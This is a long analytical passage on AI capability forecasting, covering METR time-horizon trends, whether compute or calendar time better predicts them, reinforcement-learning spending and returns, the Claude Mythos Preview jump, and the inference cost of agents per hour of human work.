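Kwa and colleagues give an example of how much the doubling time matters. Growing from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to a work-month takes about eight doublings, which is 4.8 years if each takes 218 days and just under two years if each takes 89 days.

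### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. If training compute determined the horizon and methods had not changed, GPT-5's horizon should have been shorter than GPT-4.5's.

On METR's January 2026 suite, GPT-5's horizon is about three and a half hours. GPT-4.5's was very probably an hour or less, because it isn't among METR's record-setting models and the record when it was released was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes. GPT-5's horizon is therefore very probably at least three times as long, even though its training run was smaller. At an elasticity of 0.454, methods would have had to improve about 16-fold in under six months to produce that gain, whereas the usual estimates are around threefold in a year.

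This is good evidence that the size of the final training run doesn't determine the horizon over short periods. It is much weaker evidence against the proportional relationship that Whitfill and colleagues propose, because they relate the horizon to R&D compute, which includes the experiments through which OpenAI found GPT-5's methods. A company can train a smaller model while its research compute is growing quickly.

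The pair seems to fit a trend over time better than a trend over compute. A 3.5-fold gain in a little over five months almost exactly matches the 89-day doubling time that METR found for 2024 to late 2025. Part of this close match comes from METR's method, which leaves out of the trend any model that fails to beat earlier ones. A large and disappointing model such as GPT-4.5 therefore doesn't affect the trend over time, but it does affect a trend over compute if that trend includes every model.

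### Epoch AI's comparison of trend shapes

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability. The measures are the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The curves range from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

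Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted models they had not yet seen:

1. It fitted each curve to the earliest models only. For METR's horizons, the first fit used models released up to January 2024.
2. It measured the error on later models, mainly those released in the following six months.
3. It added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the process.
4. It removed observations one at a time, or in blocks, to see whether the best curve changed.

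It also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set records. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

On three of the measures, including METR's horizon, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, started from a higher level, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast. The doubling time of METR's horizon shortened by about the same factor.

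The result fits poorly with a pure calendar trend. Developers released both kinds of model during the same months, so two models with the same release date could have quite different expected horizons. It also fits poorly with a trend that depends only on the size of training runs, since nothing suggests that training compute jumped when the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, models began to produce reasoning text, developers used more reinforcement learning, and they let models use more compute while answering. The comparison cannot show which of these changes mattered. All eight curves are functions of time, and none has compute as an input.

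WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also warns that a break is hard to detect because the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. If the speed-up depends on reinforcement learning, it will last only as long as developers can keep increasing that training.

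Growth rates estimated from the pair of lines are uncertain, because on any one measure several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and the curves diverge quickly once extended past the data.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Opus 4.6. Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI from internal and public benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the company's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

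Anthropic's fitted slopes depend heavily on where the break goes. With a break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With a break one release later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The slopes differ this much because only one or two models come after the break. But the jump also appears outside Anthropic's figures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and places Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend.

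If a sudden increase in training compute caused the jump, it would be close to the experiment needed to separate the effects of compute and time, because compute would have grown faster than usual and the horizon would have risen with it. Several people have interpreted the jump this way. Todd considers four explanations and finds two the most plausible: a fluke, which includes Anthropic catching up after lagging on the index, and an unusually large increase in training compute that the company cannot keep repeating. His evidence for the larger training run is that Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) calls Mythos very plausibly the first of a generation of models with ten trillion parameters or more, made practical by new chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. The post describes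 itself as highly speculative and claims no inside information.

A model's price is a poor guide to its size. A comment on *Claude Mythos #3* estimates that the compute available in late 2025 suited a model with about one trillion active parameters, meaning those used to process any given token (word fragment). Such a model could sell for roughly $2.60 per million input tokens, while Anthropic charges $25 for Mythos. The commenter concludes that Mythos does not have ten trillion active parameters, in which case most of its price reflects something other than size. Mythos could still have ten trillion parameters in total, since large models commonly use only a fraction of them at a time.

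The 10^27 FLOP figure that circulates for Mythos's training run is also a guess, made by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He wrote that he was speculating from Anthropic's overall supply of compute. Even if he is right, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that 10^27 FLOP is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend predicts for a frontier model at that date, so Mythos could be a large step for Anthropic but an ordinary one for the industry. Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion about capability, according to *Claude Mythos #3*. He converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and found that Mythos broke Anthropic's trend line without speeding up progress at the frontier across companies, because Claude models had gone from well below OpenAI's to narrowly ahead. Greenblatt disputes that Naam's analysis is meaningful.

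The elasticity from Llama and Qwen gives a rough idea of how much of Mythos's longer horizon could come from a larger training run. From Mythos's index score, Todd estimates a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, 3.3 times Opus 4.6's. If Anthropic trained a model five times as large on the same amount of text, compute rose fivefold and the horizon should have roughly doubled. If it also used five times as much text, compute rose 25-fold and the horizon should have grown 4.3-fold. Todd's estimate falls between these two figures, so a larger run could account for all or only part of the increase.

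The horizon itself is also uncertain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the index gain into a horizon of 87 hours, well above the 55-hour upper bound of METR's interval. Extending the trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives 15 to 19 hours by April, depending on the doubling time, so METR's lower bound of 16 hours is consistent with no jump above the trend.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance, and said that it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It withheld the details as sensitive, although external reviewers saw more. Anthropic was ruling out its AI systems as the cause of the acceleration, not comparing better methods with more compute, although some readers take its statement as evidence for better methods. A larger training run is also the work of human researchers, so the attribution is consistent with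 either explanation. The company added that it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

A later result favours a one-off step. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, had an index score back on the old line. A general improvement in methods should have raised both models' scores, while a benefit of size would have raised only the score of the larger model, Mythos Preview. This isn't conclusive, because Anthropic may have settled Opus 4.7's methods before the advance.

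The other observation comes from the rest of 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that the horizon would exceed 11,000 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every month from Mythos on, a case it considered unlikely. METR's November update puts the frontier at about a work week. If Todd's estimate of 40 hours for April was right, the frontier barely moved in the following seven months, as one would expect if a single large model had arrived early. But Todd's figure was not a measurement, and METR had changed its task suite by November.

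### The argument from Moore's law

Some people expect time horizons to keep following a straight line against dates even if growth in inputs slows. Their best argument comes from semiconductors. A commenter made it in reply to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post introducing a forecasting model in which the trend bends if inputs slow.

The AI Futures model starts from METR's trend in time horizon against release date and replaces each date with its estimate of effective compute at that date, which it gets by simulating progress with human researchers only. It then extends the trend in horizon against effective compute until the horizon is long enough for an AI to replace a company's programmers. Since future effective compute depends on investment, the forecast date is later if investment slows.

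The commenter accepted that the trend would break if investment stopped completely or if AI systems began to speed up research massively. Otherwise, the commenter expected a straight line against dates to predict better than a model that tries to track investment. The commenter's evidence was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a plot that the commenter had the AI model Claude produce, chip progress followed the calendar more closely than it followed the industry's revenue and investment. Cumulative investment fitted notably better than yearly investment, but still slightly worse than the calendar. Shifting the investment data by three years, to allow for the delay between spending and results, made no important difference. The commenter concluded that a forecaster who had modelled chip investment in 1990 would have made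 bad predictions.

The commenter's explanation was that in much of progress each step depends on the last, so extra money speeds it up only a little. Some things get easier over time and others get harder, and these effects roughly cancel unless one becomes very large.

Several replies weaken the case. If a massive change in investment would break the trend, a moderate change should affect it somewhat, and the commenter gives no threshold below which investment stops mattering. A slowdown in AI compute could well be large enough to matter. Semiconductor investment also grew far more steadily than AI investment has, so the history of chips includes few sharp changes in investment that could have tested the claim.

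Chips and horizons also improve for different reasons. Manufacturers get better at making chips as they make more of them, a pattern known as a learning curve or Wright's law. Cumulative production grew exponentially, so the learning curve also produced a straight line against time. The horizon looks more like a scaling law, where a model's performance depends on the compute and methods used to build it, not on how many models the industry has built. Under a scaling law, it is natural to plot the horizon against effective compute.

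Evidence from a wider range of technologies supports a trend over time less than evidence from semiconductors does. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared trends over time with Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, across 62 technologies. Wright's law predicted costs slightly better. The difference was small because production in most of those industries had grown exponentially, which makes the effects of time and production hard to separate, as time and compute are in the AI data.

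The semiconductor fit also ends in 2010, about when the original form of Moore's law stopped holding. The commenter conceded that cumulative investment would probably do better after that date, but thought this was only because investment had slowed in response to the end of Moore's law. That may be right, in which case the later years can't show whether investment drives progress or the reverse. But leaving them out also discards the years when the two series finally diverged. The commenter also doubted whether the horizon corresponds to transistor counts at all, and suggested that it might be closer to clock speed, which stopped rising in the mid-2000s while transistor counts kept growing.

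## Reinforcement learning spending

After 2024, time horizons grew much faster than total training compute, and the leading explanation is growth in reinforcement learning (RL) compute. RL began as a tiny part of each training run, so developers could increase it many times over while barely raising the run's cost. Once RL makes up a large part of the run, it can grow only as fast as total training compute. If growth in RL compute caused the speed-up, horizon growth should slow at about that point.

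### How RL lengthens the horizon

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage they call pre-training. RL comes afterwards. For a coding agent it works like this:

1. The developer builds an environment. It contains a copy of a software project, the tools an engineer would use, a task such as fixing a bug, and a program that checks the result, for example by running tests.
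2. The model attempts the task several times. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. The checking program gives each attempt a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices behind the better attempts become more likely, and the model goes on to another task.

Most of the computation in this loop is inference. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* explains that in GRPO, the algorithm the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the model writes several answers to each question before it learns from them.

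Reinforcement learning (RL) lowers an agent's error rate on each step, which matters most in long tasks. It can also teach the agent to test its work, notice mistakes and go back, which ordinary text seldom shows. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, lists accurate multi-step execution and coherence on long coding problems among the aims of its RL stage. Cursor trains the model in the same software its customers use, so that training resembles real use.

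Learning from long tasks also takes more compute, because a pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information however long the attempt took. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that R1's RL training generated about 2 trillion tokens. At 9,000 tokens per attempt, roughly the length R1's answers reached, that is about 220 million attempts. If an attempt at a task of several hours takes a million tokens, the same output covers only 2 million attempts.

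### How long RL can outgrow the total

Suppose RL takes 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. RL's share then multiplies by 2.5 every year, from 1% to 2.5%, 6%, 16%, 39% and, after five years, 98%. In general, RL fills the whole budget after

T = ln(1/s) / ln(r/g)

years, where s is its starting share, r is the yearly growth factor of RL compute and g is that of the total. The table keeps the 1% start and the fourfold total, and varies r.

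| RL growth per year | Time until RL is half of training compute | Time until RL is all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 30× | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 100× | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000× | 9 months | 10 months |

The last row matches the pace of growth between OpenAI's first two reasoning models, o1 and o3. OpenAI said that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI takes this to mean RL compute.

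Growth in RL compute would have to slow before RL took up all training compute, since a model needs pre-training to learn language and facts. In the tenfold example, compute for pre-training starts to shrink after about four and a half years. If the horizon were a power law in RL compute and nothing else changed, slowing RL compute growth from tenfold to fourfold a year would cut the horizon's growth rate by 40%, lengthening a doubling time of 3.5 months to 5.8 months. Slowing from 1,000-fold to fourfold would cut the rate by 80%.

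The budget in this calculation is the compute used to train a released model. A company could enlarge it by taking compute from experiments, but this would add little time. OpenAI's total R&D compute in 2024 was roughly ten times what its final training runs used. Devoting all R&D compute to RL would leave none for research, and would extend the tenfold case by two and a half years and the o1-to-o3 pace by five months.

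### RL's actual share

The largest developers keep the split between pre-training and RL confidential, so the available figures come from outside estimates and from smaller companies. In the table, the o1 figure is a rough estimate by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling. The Grok 4 figure is based on a chart that xAI showed at the model's launch, which Ord describes in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. Epoch AI estimated the figures for DeepSeek, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Composer figures come from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) and *Composer 2.5*.

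| Model | Date | RL compute relative to pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 2024 | about 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | early 2025 | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 2025 | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 2025 | under 0.01% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 100% |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | February 2026 | over 100%, counting all post-training |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 2026 | about 570%, counting additional pre-training |

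Several rows are weak evidence about the frontier. Nvidia and Microsoft needed little RL because they first trained their models on worked answers written by stronger reasoning models. Cursor's ratios are high partly because it starts from a base model that another company pre-trained. Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor reports that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and RL together. Composer 1.5 is better evidence of how quickly RL can be scaled up, since Cursor increased RL 20-fold on the same pre-trained model within a few months.

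Only judgements are available of how much the largest companies spend on RL. SemiAnalysis wrote in June 2025 that these companies generally spent little on RL compared with pre-training. By October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to spending as much on RL as on pre-training, though not quite there. If RL spending had kept growing at close to the previous year's pace, it would have matched pre-training spending within months.

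RL's share of compute could settle well above half. A commenter on *How well does RL scale?*, the forum version of Ord's essay, argued that RL teaches skills that no amount of text can. Developers might therefore give RL 70% of compute even if 5% would be the best share for skills that text can also teach. The commenter also expected natural text to run short in training runs of about 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, which would push more compute towards RL.

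### What RL compute buys

Ord's estimate of RL's returns starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot scores on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic axis. With 100 times more inference compute, the model's score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, a slope roughly half as steep. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 has a similar slope, with 10,000 times more RL compute raising the score from 26% to 88%.

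Ord then converts this into generations of GPT models, each of which used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. He relies on estimates that 100 times more training gives the same improvement as about 1,000 times more inference. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, so matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take 1,000,000 times more RL.

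Increasing RL added little to the total cost of training while RL was small. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that cost, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord estimates that developers had raised RL compute a million-fold by October 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training, and that the next million-fold increase would cost a million times as much. At fourfold growth a year, that increase would take ten years.

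The million-fold figure multiplies two rough conversions, so a small error in either can change it a lot. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also criticises the data behind it, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the slopes are based on a handful of points. Better algorithms can change the slope too. In one academic comparison, at far smaller scale, a newer RL method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it cost almost nothing. Epoch AI thinks developers have probably raised the returns since then, largely through better and more varied tasks.

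It is also unclear why RL scales so badly. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimated that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from RL than from pre-training. But a commenter on the forum version of his later essay pointed out that a constant inefficiency shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. For the slope to fall, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on.

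Ord noted in reply that R1's answers lengthened steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. This halves the slope on a logarithmic scale. The commenter guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, compared with Ord's figure of three times. A GPT-sized step would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, or five to seven years if that compute grows fourfold a year.

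The time horizon has responded to RL more strongly than Ord's figure alone would suggest. If RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, its elasticity should be about 0.15, a third of the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues measured on Llama and Qwen. Ten times more RL would then make the horizon 1.4 times as long, but from o1 to o3 it became 2.8 times as long, rising from 39 to 110 minutes. However, Ord's figure holds the length of the model's reasoning fixed. He argues that RL helps mostly by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, so he would expect extra inference to account for the rest of the increase.

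If RL improves agents mainly by making them reason for longer, customers have to pay for the gain on every task, and progress stops when they can no longer afford it. Ryan Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) counters that an agent can use more compute simply because it is doing a larger task. For example, an agent might do a one-hour task for $3, and its successor, after more RL, might do an eight-hour task for $24. The successor uses eight times the compute but costs the same fraction of a human's wage. Greenblatt counts a gain as inference scaling only if that fraction rises. He suspects that most progress in 2025 left it about the same, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

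Greenblatt illustrated his argument with invented data, and Ord responded with data from METR. The curves of horizon against cost for OpenAI's successive models cross, so a model with more RL is cheaper than one with less at some task lengths and more expensive at others. Greenblatt objected that METR had made those curves by cutting off runs at each cost level, which understates what an agent could do if its developer had tuned it for a small budget. Ord accepted the point. A later analysis, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, recalculated METR's horizons with a cap on spending per task. Since 2024, the horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost or uncapped. Greenblatt therefore seems to be right about METR's tasks.

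Slower growth in reinforcement learning (RL) compute could slow the growth of AI agents' time horizons even if long tasks remained cheap to run, because low running costs don't reduce the cost of the training that produces RL's gains.

### Forecasts that the fast pace would fade

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. From 2026 it would grow at the overall rate of about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow. Epoch AI also said progress could stay fast if most of the gains had come from better data and algorithms.

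The forecast for compute was fairly accurate. xAI reached parity in July 2025 and Cursor had exceeded parity by February 2026, though the largest companies' shares remain unknown. The possible slowdown in capabilities is harder to check.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026 that METR did not write, applies the same reasoning to time horizons. Its author took the recent doubling time to be about 3.5 months and thought RL could keep scaling quickly for probably not much more than another year. The author's best guess was that growth would slow during 2026 and fully return to seven-month doublings in 2027, but that the gains would remain. Two years at the fast pace leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at the old pace, which puts them two years ahead of the old trend. Developers got this lead without raising total compute any faster than before. The author took that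 as a sign that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed, since companies can find new methods, such as RL, that start out cheap.

METR's November 2026 update allows a rough test of whether horizon growth has slowed. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. METR found a horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, released a little over nine months later. An immediate return to seven-month doublings would have given about 13 hours, a steady slowdown that reached seven months at the end of 2026 about 24 hours, and continued 3.5-month doublings about 34 hours. Because METR's error bars are wide and it changed its task suite, the result is evidence against an abrupt return to seven-month doublings but does not distinguish a gradual slowdown from no slowdown.

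Other evidence does suggest that the boost from scaling up RL is fading, including the apparent standstill after Claude Mythos Preview. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* found that 80% horizons, which are in the range where METR has more tasks, stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly while developers scaled up RL, and returned to their earlier slope after o3. Another commenter found that Claude Opus 4.6 lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. These comments date from early 2026 and rely on few models, and nobody had found an equally clear slowdown in 50% horizons.

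If RL's share did reach its limit and the time horizon kept growing at the same pace, something else must have sustained that growth, and pre-training is one candidate. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and has since fixed problems with its pre-training. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that better pre-training also improved the results of the RL that followed, so the same RL compute can produce larger gains with a larger base model. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. That increase gives RL room to grow again, but the company has to pay for all of it. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord wrote in early 2026 that the recent gains from RL were not sustainable and that developers would settle on a mix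 of pre-training, RL and inference.

### Tasks as the scarce input

A rival explanation is that the supply of training tasks limits time horizons more than compute does. On this view, agents fail mostly at steps unlike anything they have practised, and longer tasks are more likely to include such a step. Adding varied, realistic tasks leaves fewer unfamiliar steps, while repeating old tasks with more compute soon stops helping. Time horizons would then depend on the range of tasks developers can provide, and would have grown with compute only because developers expanded both together.

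Developers seem to be spending money on RL tasks. Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, said that most of its work was now for RL (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Cursor credits Composer 2.5's gains partly to more complex environments. The pattern of progress is also consistent with this spending. The speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and horizons in visual computer use lag far behind, whereas general gains from compute should have spread more evenly.

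Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied problems for RL. Long tasks make this harder, since someone has to design both a project that takes a skilled person weeks and a check that an agent cannot pass by cheating. A shortage of tasks may also explain part of RL's poor returns. The commenter who questioned Ord's slope argued that while RL used little compute, adding compute was much cheaper than adding data, so developers overtrained on the tasks they had. As compute becomes the larger expense, spending on more tasks becomes the better choice, and the returns to RL should move closer to those of pre-training.

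The effects of compute and training environments are hard to separate, because a model needs compute to learn from a new environment. In mathematics and coding, where software can generate and check problems automatically, developers can use compute to produce much of the training data. Elsewhere, people have to write the tasks or judge the results, so more chips help less. If tasks are the scarce input, a shortage of chips or power would slow the growth of time horizons by less than the compute-based model predicts. A fall in investment would still slow it, because developers pay for environments out of the same budgets as compute.

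## Inference budgets and the cost of long tasks

A developer pays to train a model once, but every task an agent attempts adds an inference cost, which is higher for longer tasks. METR's time horizons leave this cost out, so an agent can reach a one-week horizon before anyone would find it worth paying to run on week-long tasks. How long it takes for such tasks to become worth the price depends on how fast inference gets cheaper and how much more of it each new model needs.

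### How spending raises success

The simplest way to spend more is to let the model reason for longer. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested an agent on five coding tasks at several levels of thinking effort. On one task, from the astronomy library Astropy, the agent succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort when given the original issue text. Given a structured specification instead, it succeeded 99.6% of the time. On most of the other tasks, it nearly always succeeded at every effort level. Extra reasoning therefore helps mainly on tasks near the limit of the agent's ability, and a clearer specification can help just as much.

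An agent can also take more steps, for example to run tests or fix its mistakes. At each step the model processes the record of all earlier steps, so total input grows faster than the number of steps. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model processes about 5 million input tokens over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200. The cost grows more slowly than the input because providers charge much less for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed. In the coding experiment, cached input made up 90% of the tokens at low effort but 27% of the cost, while the model's output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

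Retries and parallel attempts help only if something, such as a test suite, can identify the successful attempt. They also help less than they would if attempts were independent, in which case an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed about another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, four attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 65%, and no number of attempts raises it above 67%.

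Inference can also partly replace training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates that each tenfold reduction in training compute requires about 25 times as much inference (roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude) to reach the same score. The ratio is higher on harder, longer tasks, where larger models gain more from each extra token. If compute growth slowed, a company could use more inference to make up for smaller training runs, but this would work worst on the tasks that matter most for long horizons.

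### The budgets METR allows

METR runs each agent six times on every task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and then checks whether the agent had enough tokens. It doesn't publish these limits alongside its chart. It told Toby Ord that its headline figures are meant to show the best performance a model can reach regardless of cost, so it keeps spending until performance stops improving. The amount spent is sometimes just enough to reach that plateau and sometimes many times more.

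How much a higher spending limit would change a result depends on where the agent is on its curve of horizon against cost. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* identifies two points on these curves. At the "sweet spot", where the agent is cheapest per hour of human work, doubling the budget roughly doubles the horizon. At the "saturation point", further along the curve, 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. From there, doubling the budget adds 7% and multiplying it by ten adds 26%, both small compared with METR's error bars.

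METR can't always be sure that an agent has reached its plateau. It published GPT-5's curve partly to show that it might have stopped too early. Some curves also jump at the end, because the model gives no answer until it has almost used up its budget.

MIRI reports that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, which complicates comparisons across years. If METR kept the same limit, it would understate newer models' horizons and make the trend look too slow. If it raised the limit for each generation, some of the growth in horizons would come from larger budgets. Horizons grew about as fast in the analysis that capped spending per task, which is the best evidence that budgets did not drive the recent trend.

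That evidence may not carry over to much longer tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges that a time horizon does not fully specify the agent's budget. This matters little if the agent stops improving well before it costs as much as a human. It matters a great deal if the agent is still improving at that point, because the measured horizon then depends on the budget METR chooses.

### Cheaper capabilities, costlier frontier models

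The price of reaching a fixed level of capability has fallen quickly, while the cost of running the newest models at their best has risen. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both. They combined the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

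The coefficient β₂ measures how the price changes each year at a constant score. The logit transformation stretches out scores close to 0% and 100%. The table gives results for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Its last column, calculated from the coefficients, shows how much more slowly scores improved when the cost of running the benchmark was held fixed.

| Benchmark | Yearly price fall at a fixed score | 90% interval | Score growth lost at fixed cost |
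|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 48% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 19% |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the price falls as five- to tenfold a year. Of the three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to METR's tasks, but its estimate is based on 13 data points, and the interval around that estimate includes a rise in prices. All three estimated falls were smaller when the analysis included models that were not on the price-performance frontier.

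Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next gain in score needs 100 times as much of it, so the record-setting run costs ten times more. Greenblatt's point that agents use more compute because they do larger tasks explains little of this rise, because the benchmarks and the human work they represent stayed the same. The costs started very low, however. The median model on the GPQA price-performance frontier cost eight cents to run through the whole benchmark. The rate of increase is uncertain, because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models.

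In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower fall in prices. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and tracked the price per token at constant capability. That price fell by about 40% a year (1.7-fold) from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. It didn't fall at all during the first seven months of 2026.

Much of the difference comes from what each study measures. Gundlach and colleagues focus on the cheapest ways to reach a given score. Zhu's index covers models across the full range of capability, so it is closer to what a buyer pays if they don't switch to the best deal each month. It also uses list prices, which may not reflect growing discounts for large customers.

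The price of completing a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token, and newer models may use more or fewer tokens on the same task. Zhu's data don't establish a fall in the quality-adjusted price per completed task, but they are too thin to rule one out. Zhu applied token counts from a single set of measurements, made in July or August 2026, to all earlier months. Zhu's per-task price series also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in a dataset by Emberson and Roodman, who estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu says the series cannot test this estimate.

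### What an agent costs per hour of human work

Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task as long as the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the time the task takes a human. If an agent with a two-hour horizon spends $20 on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly it finishes. He read these costs off METR's chart of horizon against spending in December 2025, with human engineers at $120 an hour.

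At their most cost-effective task lengths, agents cost far less than people, from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3. They became much more expensive near the limits of their time horizons. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

Suppose an engineer can complete a two-hour task for $240, and GPT-5 can attempt it for the same amount with a 50% chance of success. If the agent fails, the engineer has to do the task anyway. Trying the agent first therefore costs $240 plus half of $240, or $360 on average, which is worse than not using it. In general, trying the agent first saves money only if

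a + v < p × h

where a is the agent's cost per attempt, v is the cost of checking its work, p is its chance of success and h is the human's cost. At a 50% success rate, the agent and the checking together have to cost less than half as much as the human. On a 45-minute task, GPT-5 costs about $10 and the engineer $90, so the agent saves money as long as checking costs less than $35, or about 17 minutes of the engineer's time.

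The table shows how far agent prices had to fall before trying the agent first would break even, if checking is free. The last three columns show how long that fall takes at the top and bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range and at the rate of Zhu's index.

| Agent and task | Agent's cost | Human's cost | Price fall needed | At 10× a year | At 5× a year | At 1.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
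| GPT-5, 45 minutes | $10 | $90 | none | none | none | none |
| GPT-5, 2 hours | $240 | $240 | 2× | 4 months | 5 months | 16 months |
| o3, 1.5 hours | $525 | $180 | 5.8× | 9 months | 13 months | 41 months |

Ord suspected that METR's estimated prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. If they were three times too high, GPT-5 was already worth trying on two-hour tasks. He also had data on only a handful of models, and he described the evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially as moderate. He concluded that practical uses of agents would increasingly lag behind METR's trend.

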